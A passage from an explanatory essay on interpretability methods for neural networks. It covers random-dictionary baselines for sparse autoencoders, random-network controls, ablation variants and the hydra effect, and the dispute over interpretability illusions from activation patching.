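| Autoencoder | Explained variance | Accuracy of the best single entry | Editing score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
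| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

The accuracy column shows how well a probe detected a concept, such as a review's sentiment, from the single entry that best separated the examples. For the editing score, researchers replace some entries' values to change one fact, such as the country Paris is in, and check that other facts about Paris stay the same. In a separate test of descriptions, soft-frozen features scored 0.88 and fully trained ones 0.90.

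No single baseline matches trained autoencoders on every measure, although Korznikov and colleagues summarise these results by saying that the baselines match them. The frozen decoder comes closest in probing, and the soft-frozen decoder comes closest in editing and descriptions. Across all the layers and models they tested, trained autoencoders were significantly better than frozen versions in all 30 comparisons of explained variance, 21 of 30 in probing and 20 of 30 in editing. Each condition had only three training runs, so the other comparisons don't establish that the two were equal.

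The scores in the last two columns also look closer than they are, because their baselines are not zero. Guessing gives a probing accuracy of 0.5, and an edit that changes nothing should score about 0.5, because the editing score averages success in changing the target fact with success in leaving the others alone. Above these baselines, the frozen decoder achieves 87 per cent of the trained autoencoder's gain in probing, but only about a quarter of its gain in editing.

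A frozen-decoder autoencoder for Llama 3 8B failed completely, explaining none of the variance and scoring 0.500 in probing. Its editing score was still 0.485, compared with 0.527 for the fully trained version, which confirms that the editing score stays high even when an autoencoder fails. At that layer, and at a later layer of Gemma, even the trained autoencoders scored only 0.51 to 0.53 in editing, so the baselines' similar scores there are weak evidence about random dictionaries.

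The probing test is also too imprecise to detect some of the differences reliably. Chanin ran the standard version repeatedly on one autoencoder and estimated that two individual scores must be at least 0.035 apart for the difference to be reliable. The frozen decoder's deficit of 0.03 is below that threshold. A variant with 113 datasets instead of five could detect differences of 0.004, so it would be a better test of the same baselines.

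The frozen encoder is the most informative baseline for the claim that a feature encodes a concept, because it is the only one with random input directions. The frozen decoder still has a trained encoder, so its features respond to whatever that encoder learned to detect, and a good description of one is no evidence that random detectors are easy to describe. With the frozen encoder, only about 30 per cent of features had description scores above 0.7 (guessing scores 0.5). Its probing accuracy of 0.64 comes from the best of tens of thousands of random detectors, some of which will match a concept by chance.

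### How far a soft-frozen entry can turn

The soft-frozen results seem the most damaging to autoencoders, since directions close to random did almost as well as trained ones. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that, for a dictionary of 73,728 random directions, the chance that any soft-frozen entry could line up exactly with a given concept is less than one in 10³¹⁵. They infer that the autoencoder must work by combining nearly fixed random directions.

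But an entry can be useful without pointing exactly at a concept. A cosine similarity of 0.8 allows it to turn about 37 degrees. Let r be its random starting direction and u the direction of a concept, and suppose that the two are at right angles, as random directions in 2,304 dimensions very nearly are. The entry can then move to

d = 0.8r + 0.6u

This has length 1, because 0.64 + 0.36 = 1, and its cosine similarity to r is 0.8, just within the limit. Its similarity to u is 0.6. A random direction typically has a similarity to u of about 1/√2,304, or 0.02, so the small turn has made the entry about 29 times as well aligned with the concept. The closest of 73,728 random directions would reach only about 0.09. In a space with so many dimensions, a direction can stay close to a random one and still gain a large component along a concept, so it is misleading to describe the entry as "near its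 starting point".

Korznikov and colleagues repeated the test with stricter minimum similarities of 0.9 and 0.95, which still allow an entry to reach similarities of about 0.44 and 0.31 to a chosen concept. At 0.95, explained variance fell to 0.69, probing accuracy to 0.64 and the editing score to 0.68. The soft-frozen autoencoder is better understood as a partly trained dictionary than as a random one. Its success shows that the tests tolerate large errors in the directions, so passing them does not establish that a feature's exact direction is the network's own.

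Other comparisons found larger benefits from training. *Sparse Autoencoders Are a Shared Coordinate System for Symbolic Matching* (2026) used feature activations to match corresponding items in collections such as formal mathematics and terms in different languages. Replacing the trained encoder with a random one of the same width and sparsity made the results significantly worse in 16 of 17 comparisons. The random encoder also did worse than the original activation vectors. *Decomposing Earth Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) studied vectors that summarise places on Earth. In one dataset, a random dictionary left 47 per cent of the variance unexplained, compared with 8.4 per cent for a trained one. In an artificial test in *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026), a dictionary from a trained TopK autoencoder matched the known features with a score of 0.87, compared with 0.30 for a random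 dictionary.

Korznikov and colleagues later narrowed their conclusion. An early abstract of *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* stated that current autoencoders "do not reliably decompose models' internal mechanisms". The abstract for the 2026 ICML conference concludes instead that the evaluation metrics cannot certify that an autoencoder has learned meaningful features. The evidence supports this narrower conclusion. Korznikov and colleagues recommend training all three baselines alongside any new autoencoder and reporting the difference on each metric separately, which would also show whether any single baseline matches the autoencoder on every metric.

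### The dead salmon and the random BERT

Random controls have a precedent in neuroscience. In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found places in its brain whose signals predicted the emotions in the photographs, because it tested many places without correcting for the number of tests. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that interpretability research has a similar problem, but that a statistical correction would solve only part of it.

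In the paper's own example, researchers ran a BERT with random weights on 300 sentences from film reviews and averaged each sentence's token vectors. They looked for correlations between sentiment and the main directions of variation in each layer. Several correlations passed the usual 5 per cent threshold without correction for multiple comparisons, and a probe also predicted sentiment better than chance. The correlations would probably disappear after correction, but the probe's success seems to reflect a real signal. A word such as "awful" has the same embedding wherever it appears, and a random network preserves some of this information, so a probe can learn which words are common in bad reviews.

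The paper distinguishes four ways an explanation can fail. The last column gives an example of each, using the neuron said to encode threats.

| Failure | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Estimation error | The result depends on the sample, the random seed or uncorrected multiple tests | N beats the control on one set of messages but not on another |
| Misspecification | Even the best explanation of the permitted kind fits badly | No single concept predicts N's activation well |
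| Non-identifiability | Several incompatible explanations fit equally well | "Threats" and "violent verbs" agree on every message tested |
| Mismatch between measurement and claim | The analysis measures something other than what the claim is about | A probe can detect threats, so a researcher claims that the network uses N to block them |

The random BERT case involves both estimation error and a mismatch between what was measured and what was claimed. The paper proposes comparing any explanation of a trained network with explanations the same method produces for a set of random networks, then calculating a p-value from the trained network's rank among them. It applies this test to probes on three tasks, with 100 random networks for each.

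For sentiment, every layer of the trained BERT did much better than guessing, but none did significantly better than the random networks. BERT may still have learned something about sentiment, because its advantage over the random networks grew in the later layers. For parts of speech, only the middle layers did significantly better than the random networks. A word's embedding already contains much of the information about its part of speech, so the other layers may contain that information without having added any.

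The third task was to predict the latitude and longitude of places from their names, using Pythia-160M. Here the random networks kept the trained embeddings, which alone explained about 45 per cent of the variation in location. Random layers reduced this to about 38 per cent by the end of the network. Trained layers did slightly better than random ones, and the difference was clear by the final layers. Someone who compared the last layer only with guessing would have attributed to the layers information that mostly came from the embeddings.

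The choice of control again depends on the claim. The paper also suggests using partly trained networks, resetting a single block of layers, and randomly rotating a layer. Rotation is a good control for the claim that single neurons in the layer match concepts, as the rotated AlexNet showed, and it doesn't require running the network again. Because it removes no information, it is a poor control for the claim that a layer contains information about threats.

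### Several explanations that all pass

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* calls removing such false findings a low bar. A random network is a weak baseline, and an explanation that outperforms it may still be wrong. The deeper problem is non-identifiability, which means that no amount of data of the same kind can narrow the possible explanations to one.

The paper illustrates this with a tiny network whose input X is 0 or 1. Two internal nodes, A and B, both copy X, and the output is 1 if either of them is 1, so the output always equals X. To find which nodes produce this behaviour, a researcher tests each candidate by setting all the other nodes to zero. A alone, B alone, and both together each reproduce the output perfectly. All three explanations would beat almost any random network. Preferring the simplest explanation doesn't single one out either, because A and B are interchangeable.

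More specific interventions do separate them. If X is 1, the three explanations predict different outputs when the researcher sets one node to zero.

| Experiment with X = 1 | Actual output | Prediction if only A matters | Prediction if only B matters | Prediction if both matter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave both nodes alone | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Set A to zero | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Set B to zero | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

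Only the explanation with both nodes predicts every row correctly. The paper calls this overdetermination, since either node alone would be enough to produce the output. According to the paper, it mainly affects claims about what a network uses. Probes and autoencoders are more prone to underspecification, where many different models fit the same activations. The remedy is to restrict the permitted explanations, for instance by requiring a simpler probe, though more than one explanation may still fit.

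Researchers can measure how much ambiguity remains in dictionaries. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) pairs the entries of two autoencoders by cosine similarity, then compares both their directions and their activations. Comparing only the directions could miss pairs that point the same way but are active on different inputs.

When the evidence fits several explanations, *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends reporting all of them. The label for N would be "threats or violent verbs" until someone tested N on threats without violent verbs, such as "I know where your children go to school", and on violent verbs without threats, such as those in a boxing report.

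## Removing a neuron to see what the network loses

Comparisons with random directions and untrained networks cannot test the use claim, which requires changing the neuron's value. The simplest way is ablation, which holds the value fixed so that it no longer depends on the input, and measures how much worse the network performs:

effect of N = loss with N held fixed − loss of the intact network

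The result of removing a neuron depends on what value the researcher fixes it at, how many neurons they remove together, which inputs they measure the loss on, and what they compare it with. Researchers long disagreed about whether selective neurons matter, largely because some measured the damage over all inputs and others measured it class by class.

### What to put in the neuron's place

Zero ablation sets the neuron's activation to zero. In a transformer's MLP, each neuron's activation multiplies one row of the second matrix, so zeroing it removes that row's contribution to the output (*Language Models Have Interpretable Narrative Mechanisms*, 2026). Mean ablation sets the activation to its average over a set of inputs. In language models, the average can be taken separately at each position in the text, as in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026). Resampling, a form of patching, replaces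 the activation with its value from a run on another input.

Suppose a neuron's value always lies between 9 and 11 and averages 10. Setting it to zero changes the value by about 10, mostly by removing a constant that later layers receive for every input. Holding it at 10, which is called mean ablation, changes the value by at most 1 and removes only the variation. Mean ablation is the better test here because only the variation carries information about the input.

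Replacing a neuron's activation with its mean can do more damage than setting it to zero. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018) found this in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, using networks trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. This is probably because many neurons followed by a ReLU output 0 on most images. If a neuron is 0 on 90 per cent of images and 10 on the rest, its mean is 1. Zeroing it changes its activation on only 10 per cent of images, while mean ablation changes it on every image, to a value the neuron never takes. Resampling avoids such values by using the neuron's activation on another input, but the result depends on which input is used, so it takes many draws.

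Researchers can also ablate a direction v, by subtracting from each activation vector x its component along v:

x ← x − (v · x)v

The vector (2, 1, 4) has a value of 4.4 along the direction (0.6, 0, 0.8). Subtracting 4.4 times the direction leaves (−0.64, 1, 0.48), which has a value of zero along it. The first coordinate is now negative, which a ReLU never produces. Removing a direction that combines several neurons can therefore disturb a network in a way that zeroing a neuron does not.

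### Networks that memorise and networks that generalise

Morcos and colleagues wanted to know why some networks do well on new data and others do not. They trained networks on images with partly shuffled labels, and a network can fit shuffled labels only by memorising them. Then they zeroed more and more neurons in random order and tracked accuracy on the training images. Networks trained on shuffled labels lost accuracy sooner than networks trained on true ones. They argue that memorising uses more of a network's capacity, so zeroing neurons at random is more likely to remove something the network relies on.

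The same pattern appeared among 200 networks with the same design, trained on the same correctly labelled photographs. The five that did best on new images withstood ablation better than the five that did worst. Dropout, a training method that switches off random neurons, protected networks only up to the fraction of neurons it had switched off in training. When more neurons were removed, networks trained on shuffled labels were again much more fragile than those trained on correct labels.

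Morcos and colleagues then tested whether a neuron's class selectivity index predicts how much damage removing it does. In a small network for handwritten digits, the rank correlation between the two was 0.095, where 1 would mean that removing a more selective neuron always does more damage. In the CIFAR-10 network it was −0.428, so removing selective neurons tended to do less damage. Most of this negative correlation came from the early layers, and the later layers showed none. Pooling the layers may also have contributed, because neurons in deeper layers tend to be more selective and removing them tends to do less damage. They suggested that studying highly selective neurons may be misleading, but added that they had measured selectivity only for classes, not for features such as curves.

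### Damage to one class

Zhou, Sun and colleagues repeated the ablations in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018) and measured the drop in accuracy for each class separately. They used AlexNet and ResNet18, trained either on ImageNet or on Places, a set of photographs of 365 kinds of scene. In the AlexNet trained on Places, removing a neuron that responded to beds lowered overall accuracy only from 50.6 to 50.4 per cent, but lowered accuracy by 23 percentage points on youth hostels and by 15 on bedrooms. Removing a neuron that responded to waterfalls lowered accuracy on the waterfall class by 50 points.

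These results are compatible with those of Morcos and colleagues. If every class has the same number of test images, the overall drop is the average of the drops in the K classes:

overall drop = (drop in class 1 + drop in class 2 + … + drop in class K) / K

If removing a selective neuron lowers accuracy on one of 1,000 classes by 50 points, overall accuracy falls by 50/1,000, or 0.05 points. If removing an unselective neuron lowers accuracy on every class by 0.2 points, overall accuracy falls by 0.2 points, four times as much. A ranking by overall loss therefore places the unselective neuron well above the selective one, even though the network can barely recognise the selective neuron's class without it.

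When a neuron is removed and accuracy is measured on 365 classes, the largest drop is partly due to chance. Suppose that removing a neuron changes whether the network is right on 4 per cent of the images in each class, with gains and losses equally likely. With 200 images per class, as in Places, a class's accuracy would typically change by about 1.4 points, and the largest drop among the 365 classes would be about 4 points. Chance does not explain the result for AlexNet's last convolutional layer, where removing any one of more than half the neurons lowers accuracy on at least one class by over 10 points. Chance would be a bigger problem with ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes and only 50 test images for each, because the same calculation gives a largest drop of about 9 points.

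Zhou and colleagues also randomly rotated the layer's activations, zeroed one rotated coordinate at a time and rotated the result back. Removing these random directions did less damage to the worst-hit class than removing neurons did. Rotation preserves the length of every vector, so both sets of ablations remove the same amount of squared activation on average. The greater effect of removing neurons therefore cannot come from the size of their activations alone.

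Selectivity did predict the drop in the worst-hit class. Zhou and colleagues also trained a classifier to predict which class a neuron's removal would hurt most, using how well the neuron matched each concept in Network Dissection's list. On two networks it had not seen, the classifier was right 38.7 per cent of the time, compared with about 0.3 per cent for picking one of the 365 classes at random. Although the classifier was wrong for most neurons, this is unusually direct evidence that what a neuron responds to is related to what the network uses it for.

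A network seldom relies on one neuron to recognize a class. Removing the five neurons that mattered most to a class lowered accuracy on that class by about 28 points on average, and removing ten lowered it by more than 40, while removing random neurons made almost no difference. Picking and testing the neurons on the same images somewhat exaggerates the damage.

### Training networks to be less selective

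Ablation removes a neuron from a network that learned to work with it. It cannot show whether the network had to learn such a neuron at all. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, tested this by changing the training. They added the network's average class selectivity to the quantity that training minimises:

loss = classification loss − α · average selectivity

A negative α penalises selectivity and a positive α rewards it. With α = −1, a ResNet18 trained on a small version of ImageNet had an average selectivity of 0.22 instead of 0.35, and its accuracy on new images rose from 51.6 to 53.6 per cent. At α = −3, selectivity fell to 0.12 and accuracy was no different from the ordinary network's. A ResNet20 trained on CIFAR-10 lost no accuracy when its selectivity fell by a factor of 2.5, and only about 2 percentage points when it fell by a factor of 20. Rewarding selectivity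 lowered accuracy at every strength tested, to about 25 per cent in the worst case.

The penalty applies only to single neurons, so selectivity could shift to directions that mix several neurons. Leavitt and Morcos searched each layer for the most selective mixtures. The highest selectivity they found had also fallen, except in the last two convolutional layers, where it hardly changed with α. Near the output, some directions therefore still separated the classes well, regardless of how selective the single neurons were.

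The experiment shows that image classifiers can do well with much less class selectivity than they normally learn, but it does not show that an ordinary network doesn't use its selective neurons. Another network can learn to recognise bedrooms without a bed neuron, but Zhou and colleagues' AlexNet had one and did worse when it was removed. Ablation is therefore the more relevant test of a claim about a particular trained network.

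*Emergent Semantic Role Understanding in Language Models* (2026) makes a similar distinction for language models. Retraining after an ablation tests whether a neuron is necessary for learning to recognise a role, such as who performs an action, while ablation without retraining tests whether it is necessary for using role information the model already has. Without retraining, removing the neurons for that role had an effect of −9.4 per cent in the smallest GPT-2 and −0.8 per cent in the next size up. Removing random neurons had almost no effect in either model.

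### When removal does little

If removing a neuron has little effect, the network may not use it, or other neurons may carry the same information. Leavitt and Morcos cite work by Amjad and colleagues, who also found that selectivity did not predict the damage from removing single neurons. But when they removed many neurons at once, selectivity appeared to be beneficial. *Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* (2026) reports similar redundancy among attention heads, the parts of a transformer that carry information from one token to another. In 41 cases where removing a group of heads had made a model lose correct answers on a short language test, restoring the whole group recovered at least half the lost answers in 39. Restoring the best single head did so in only 10.

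Later layers can also respond to an ablation. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied this in a language model with 7 billion parameters, using 1,209 factual prompts such as "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of". They replaced one layer's output with its output on other prompts and measured the change in the score of the model's preferred next word. The direct effect is the change when every other layer keeps its original output. An ordinary ablation measures the total effect, which includes the responses of later layers.

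In most layers, the total effect of removing the layer was smaller than its direct effect, even though breaking one layer may disrupt others. After one attention layer was removed, a later attention layer often contributed more than before. McGrath and colleagues named this increase the hydra effect, after the monster that grows new heads. Late MLPs, which normally lower the score of the preferred word, also lowered it less. At middle layers, these responses together made up for about 70 per cent of the loss. Dropout trains networks to cope with missing parts, but this model was trained without it, so dropout cannot explain the result. The experiment removed whole layers, so it does not show how much later layers would make up for the loss of a single neuron.

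Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, dispute that anything is being repaired. They argue that the later components were already working against the earlier signal before the ablation, and that their response follows a straight line:

response = own contribution + γ · λ

Here λ is the size of the change in the signal, and γ is a constant for each component that ablation does not change. In four language models judging factual statements, 68 of 81 later directions followed such a line.

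An example with made-up numbers shows why this matters for a claim about a neuron. Suppose neuron N adds 10 to the score for blocking a message. In one network, a backup adds 7 only if N is missing. In another, a counterweight always subtracts 70 per cent of whatever N adds.

| Removed | Score with a backup | Score with a counterweight |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10 | 3 |
| N only | 7 | 0 |
| The later component only | 10 | 10 |
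| Both | 0 | 0 |

Removing N lowers the score by 3 in both networks, although its direct effect is 10. The drop of 3 correctly measures N's net effect if the later component is a counterweight, but greatly understates what N does in the intact network if that component is a backup. Removing the later component shows which it is, because the score rises only if the component is a counterweight.

The effect of removing a single neuron can be too small to measure. Mishra (2026), in *The Fragility of Reasoning-Importance Attribution for Pruning Language Models*, ablated MLP neurons in a model with 1.5 billion parameters while it worked through school mathematics problems. The median effect of a single neuron on the loss was 0.000024, below the 0.0001 that rounding errors could produce. The correlation between rankings from two halves of the data was 0.059 for single neurons, 0.367 for groups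 of 30 neurons, and 0.781 for groups of 100.

Mishra also found that removing a group of 100 neurons raised the loss in 90 per cent of cases, although the separate effects of the neurons in each group always added up to a reduction. He concludes that the effects of single neurons cancel out. But this is weak evidence of cancellation, because each separate effect is below the rounding level and the sum of 100 of them may be mostly error. Averaging over tokens may also hide specialised neurons, just as averaging over classes hid the bed neuron. If removing a neuron raises the loss by 0.5 on one token in 10,000, its average effect is 0.00005, which is too small to show after rounding.

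### When removal does too much

A large effect can be just as misleading if the ablation takes the network outside its normal range. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) warns that zero may lie outside the values a neuron naturally takes, so setting the neuron to zero can lower performance for reasons unrelated to its function. The paper instead replaces each neuron's activation with its activation from an alternative run.

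*Tiny Brains, Giant Impact* (Ji, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives an extreme example of general damage. The researchers counted every row or column of a model's weight matrices as a neuron and looked for neurons that were strongly active on four very different prompts. Zeroing 90 such neurons, out of 1.2 million in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, reduced the model's accuracy to zero on tests of general knowledge, mathematics, programming and multilingual problems. Zeroing 90 random neurons changed little. A researcher who zeroed the first 90 but tested only threat detection would have seen it disappear and might have called them threat neurons.

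Zeroing neurons that are always strongly active is the kind of ablation most likely to cause artificial damage, so Ji and colleagues also held them at their average values. Accuracy was again zero. Unnatural activation values of zero therefore don't fully explain the damage, and Ji and colleagues conclude that the model depends on the neurons' exact values from token to token. However, holding 90 strongly active neurons at their averages simultaneously can still produce a combination that never occurs naturally.

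How severe the damage appears also depends on the test. In Qwen3-8B, the same procedure reduced accuracy to zero on all four tests, but perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts ordinary text, rose only moderately, from 15.7 to 19.5 on one text collection.

### Controls in recent studies of language models

The usual control is to remove the same number of random neurons from the same layers. *Concentrated Causal Influence, Distributed Diagnostic Information* (2026) used this control on models that classify speakers as cognitively impaired or not from recorded speech. Removing a chosen 0.5 per cent of the MLP neurons in one model reversed 88 per cent of its correct "not impaired" classifications, compared with 16 per cent for random neurons. The paper points out that this control does not account for how active the chosen neurons are. If they are ten times as active as the random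 ones, removing them changes the layer's output more, whatever they encode.

Two studies compared their results with controls matched for the size of the change. *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* (2026) looked for neurons specific to one language in Llama-3.1-8B and shifted each neuron's activation from its average on that language to its average on others. It also shifted random neurons in the same layers equally far relative to their normal variation. The damage to the target language was 1.395 for the chosen neurons and 0.013 for the random ones. *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* (2026) compared learned features that respond to a single token with other features of similar strength at the same places in the text. Removing the single-token features lowered the score of the relevant token more, while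 removing the controls had practically no effect on it.

Removing random units sometimes does about as much damage as removing the chosen ones. In *A Study of Crosslinguistic Influence in Language Models* (2026), removing selected hidden-state units lowered accuracy on a grammar test, but removing random ones lowered it by almost the same amount. This fits the earlier finding that a transformer's architecture does not privilege the axes of its residual stream.

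Comparing the chosen neurons with only a few random sets is not enough, because a random set may happen to include neurons that the network depends on heavily. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, 1,000 neurons drawn at random would include at least one of Ji and colleagues' 90 about 7 per cent of the time. *Calibrated concept profiles* compared the neurons chosen for each of 16 concepts with 320 random sets of the same size, and found that removing a few of the random sets did unusually heavy damage. Removing the chosen neurons did more damage than removing any random set for two concepts early in training and for eight by the end. All eight results remained significant after correction for the number of concepts. For the other eight concepts, removing at least one random set did as much damage.

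Testing the network on an unrelated task shows whether the damage is specific. In the speech study, removing the neurons for impairment left the models' judgements of the speaker's gender unchanged. Huang (2026), in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, used one set of examples to choose the five attention heads in GPT-2 that mattered most for copying repeated text. On another set, removing these heads did more damage than almost any of 1,000 random choices. But the evidence that they mattered more for copying than for other tasks was weak (p = 0.078), and it became weaker in a larger repeat (p = 0.274). The model's accuracy on copying was 99.5 per cent, so an ablation could make it much less confident without changing any answers. Huang therefore recommends measuring a continuous score, such as the probability of the right answer, on a task that the model gets neither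 almost always right nor almost always wrong.

What a removal experiment shows also depends on what it measures. *Do LLMs "Feel"?* (2025) zeroed the highest-ranked MLP neurons in every layer and measured how far the activations fell along an emotion direction inside the model. Zeroing the first two to four neurons per layer produced most of the drop, and zeroing more, up to 128, changed little. This shows which neurons contribute to that direction, but a further test would be needed to show that the model's writing becomes less emotional without them.

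Researchers can test every combination of neurons in a small group, which can expose backups that single ablations miss. *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026) did this for groups of seven to nine neurons, including one for choosing between "there is" and "there are". It measured how far each combination, of which there are 512 for nine neurons, moved the predictions from the original ones. However, it used 100 prompts per group on which the whole group had already proved both necessary and sufficient, so the results do not show how often the model relies on these neurons in ordinary text.

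## Changing the value along a direction

Ablation shows what a network loses without a signal. The claim that a network uses neuron N as a sign of threats also predicts what happens when the signal appears in a message that contains no threat, and patching tests that prediction. A researcher runs the network on a source input A and a base input B, then runs B again with one value taken from A. If x_A and x_B are the two activation vectors and v is a direction, the patched vector is

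x_B + (v · x_A − v · x_B)v

The bracketed term is the difference between the two inputs' values along v. The result has A's value along v and keeps B's values along every direction perpendicular to v. If v is a neuron's own axis, only that neuron changes.

In steering, the researcher chooses a strength α and adds αv to the activation vectors while a language model generates text, or holds the value along v at a fixed level. Unlike patching, which uses a value that the network produced for a real input, steering needs no source input and can move the value along v far outside the range that ordinary inputs produce.

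### What a specific effect looks like

If the network uses v as a sign of a concept, patching along v should change the output that depends on the concept but not other outputs. Changes of the same size along random directions should have less effect.

The invented network with three neurons shows why the other outputs matter. It blocks a message if N₃ is above ½ and files it under sport if N₁ − N₃ is above ½. The base message is about boxing, and the source message contains both boxing and a threat.

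| Boxing message | N₁ | N₂ | N₃ | Block? | Sport? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 1 | 1 | 0 | no | yes |
| Patched on N₃ | 1 | 1 | 1 | yes | no |
| Patched along (0.71, 0, 0.71) | 2 | 1 | 1 | yes | yes |
| Source message, for comparison | 2 | 0 | 1 | yes | yes |

Patching N₃ makes the network block the message, as the use claim predicts, but the network also stops putting the message in the sport folder. Patching along the direction that changes N₁ and N₃ together changes only the blocking decision. A researcher who recorded only whether the message was blocked would rate the two patches equally.

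The random control is easy to pass in a large layer. Suppose the later layers' output depends on the value along some direction u. A change of size s along v shifts that value by s(v · u). In a layer of 768 dimensions, the dot product of a random v with u has a size of about 1/√768, or 0.036. A direction with a dot product of 0.2 has more than five times that effect, and a larger effect than practically every random direction, although 96 per cent of its squared length comes from components perpendicular to u. Directions built for other concepts are a stricter control, as are random directions drawn to match the data's covariance.

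The researcher also has to scale the random change up to the length of the original one. Two inputs usually differ little along a random direction, so patching in A's own value there barely moves the activation vector, which gives the original direction an advantage in the comparison.

### A direction that works although the network does not use it

In *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) showed that patching along a direction can have the predicted effect even when that direction plays no part in the network's normal calculation. They call this an interpretability illusion.

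A layer could have two numbers. The first is 1 when the concept is present and −1 when it is absent, but later layers don't use it. The second is always 0 in ordinary use, though changing it would change what later layers compute. So in ordinary use, no information about the concept passes through this layer to the output.

Patching from A = (1, 0) into B = (−1, 0) along the diagonal v = (0.71, 0.71) replaces B's value along v, −0.71, with A's, 0.71. This adds 1.41 times v, which is (1, 1), and moves B from (−1, 0) to (0, 1). The second number is now 1, so the output changes as if the concept had appeared. Patching only the first number doesn't change the output, because later layers ignore that number. Patching only the second doesn't change it either, because the second number is 0 in both inputs. Replacing the whole vector gives (1, 0), which also leaves the output unchanged.

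The diagonal correlates with the concept through one number and influences the output through the other. For a direction at an angle θ to the first axis, the patch changes the second number by 2 cos θ sin θ, which is largest at 45 degrees. A search for the most effective direction will therefore select the diagonal.

Researchers run such searches with methods like distributed alignment search, which Geiger and colleagues developed. It adjusts a direction step by step until patching along it produces the outputs the researcher wants. A transformer's MLP layers have many dimensions that make the illusion possible. Each MLP layer in GPT-2 Small has 3,072 neurons but writes only 768 numbers to the residual stream, so at least 2,304 dimensions of the neurons' space have no effect on anything later.

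### The order of two names

Makelov and colleagues looked for the illusion in GPT-2 Small, using sentences such as "Mary and John went to the store. John gave a book to", which the model should complete with "Mary". Wang and colleagues had already found that attention heads in layers 7 and 8 signal whether the repeated name came first or second, and that heads in later layers use this signal to pick the other name. The MLP in layer 8 lies between these two groups of heads but seemed to contribute almost nothing.

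They used the search to find one direction among that MLP's neurons and another in the residual stream after layer 8. They then patched between sentences that differed only in the order of the names, testing on names and sentence patterns that the search had not seen. The model's preference is the score it gives the right name minus the score it gives the wrong one, and the effect of a patch is

decrease = 1 − (preference after the patch / preference before)

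A decrease of 100 per cent means that no preference is left, and anything higher means that the model now favours the wrong name.

| What they patched | Decrease in preference | Answers that switched to the wrong name |
|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP | −8% | 0.0% |
| Direction in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| Only the part of it that affects the MLP's output | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
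| Direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Only the part of it that the later name-picking heads read | 127.5% | 63.1% |

Changing the value along the MLP direction removed almost half of the preference, yet replacing the entire MLP activation made the model slightly more confident. Removing the part of the direction that cannot influence the output also eliminated most of the direction's effect, as in the two-number layer. The direction in the residual stream passed both checks and had a cosine similarity of 0.78 to the direction that most affects which name the later heads attend to. The illusion also occurs with more than one direction, since a search for 100 dimensions in the same MLP gave a decrease of only 62 per cent and showed the same dependence on the disconnected part.

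A fair control has to include a search, because the MLP direction was itself picked by a search for its effect. Random directions would not have exposed the problem. Makelov and colleagues ran such a search on an MLP with random weights, adding the change in its output to the output of the real MLP. They found a direction with an even stronger effect than the original. So the original direction's success depended on where the MLP sits in the network and hardly on anything the MLP had learned.

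They found the same pattern for facts in the larger GPT-2 XL. Patching along a single MLP direction could make the model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome, but the effect vanished when they removed the direction's disconnected part or patched the whole MLP. They also showed that such patches are closely related to ROME, a method that edits a fact by slightly changing one MLP's weights. This may explain why ROME can succeed in layers that do not seem to store the fact.

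### The dispute over the illusion

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), several of whom helped develop the search method, reject the word "illusion" in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They think the results reflect how networks distribute information over many neurons.

Wu and colleagues base part of their case on a tiny network that Makelov and colleagues had used as an illustration. For an input x, its three hidden units are (x, 0, x), and its output is twice the second unit plus the third. The third unit carries the signal, while the direction (0.71, 0.71, 0) is illusory. Wu and colleagues tested the third unit by keeping only the part of its direction that can affect the output, which is (0, 0.4, 0.2). Patching from an input of 5 into an input of 1 along the unit's full axis gives an output of 5, but patching along only this part gives 1.8, or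 20 per cent of the effect. The test therefore rejects a direction that both sides consider genuine.

This result depends on how the remaining part is scaled. Makelov and colleagues describe patching along the line on which that part lies, which means first stretching it to length 1. The hidden units then become (1, 1.6, 1.8) and the output is 5, so the third unit passes. But the illusory direction passes too, since its remaining part lies on the same line. Without the stretching, the illusory direction keeps 40 per cent of its effect, more than the genuine one. So in a network with a single output, the test does not separate the two directions, with or without the stretching. The test is more informative for an MLP with 768 outputs, and the reply's more general point still applies there. Real activations vary along directions that have no effect on later layers, and a good direction may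 well include some of that variation. Losing a little of the effect, as the residual-stream direction did, is therefore no reason to suspect a direction.

Wu and colleagues also treat the 4.2 per cent of switched answers as a failure to find anything. They point out that a model can lose half its preference for the right name without changing its answer, as when the probability of that name falls from 0.505 to 0.5025. That is true, but GPT-2 started much further from even. It favoured the right name by about 33 to 1, and a 46.7 per cent decrease in the log odds leaves odds of about 6.5 to 1. If it were genuine, that would be a considerable effect for one of several components that share a signal.

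Their criticism of the experiment on facts is harder to answer. The search trained each direction on a single pair of facts and tested it on the same pair. Such a direction may encode only "give the other answer" and would probably fail on any other fact. The experiment still shows that a patch can change an answer through a dormant route, but it is weak evidence about a search trained and tested on many facts.

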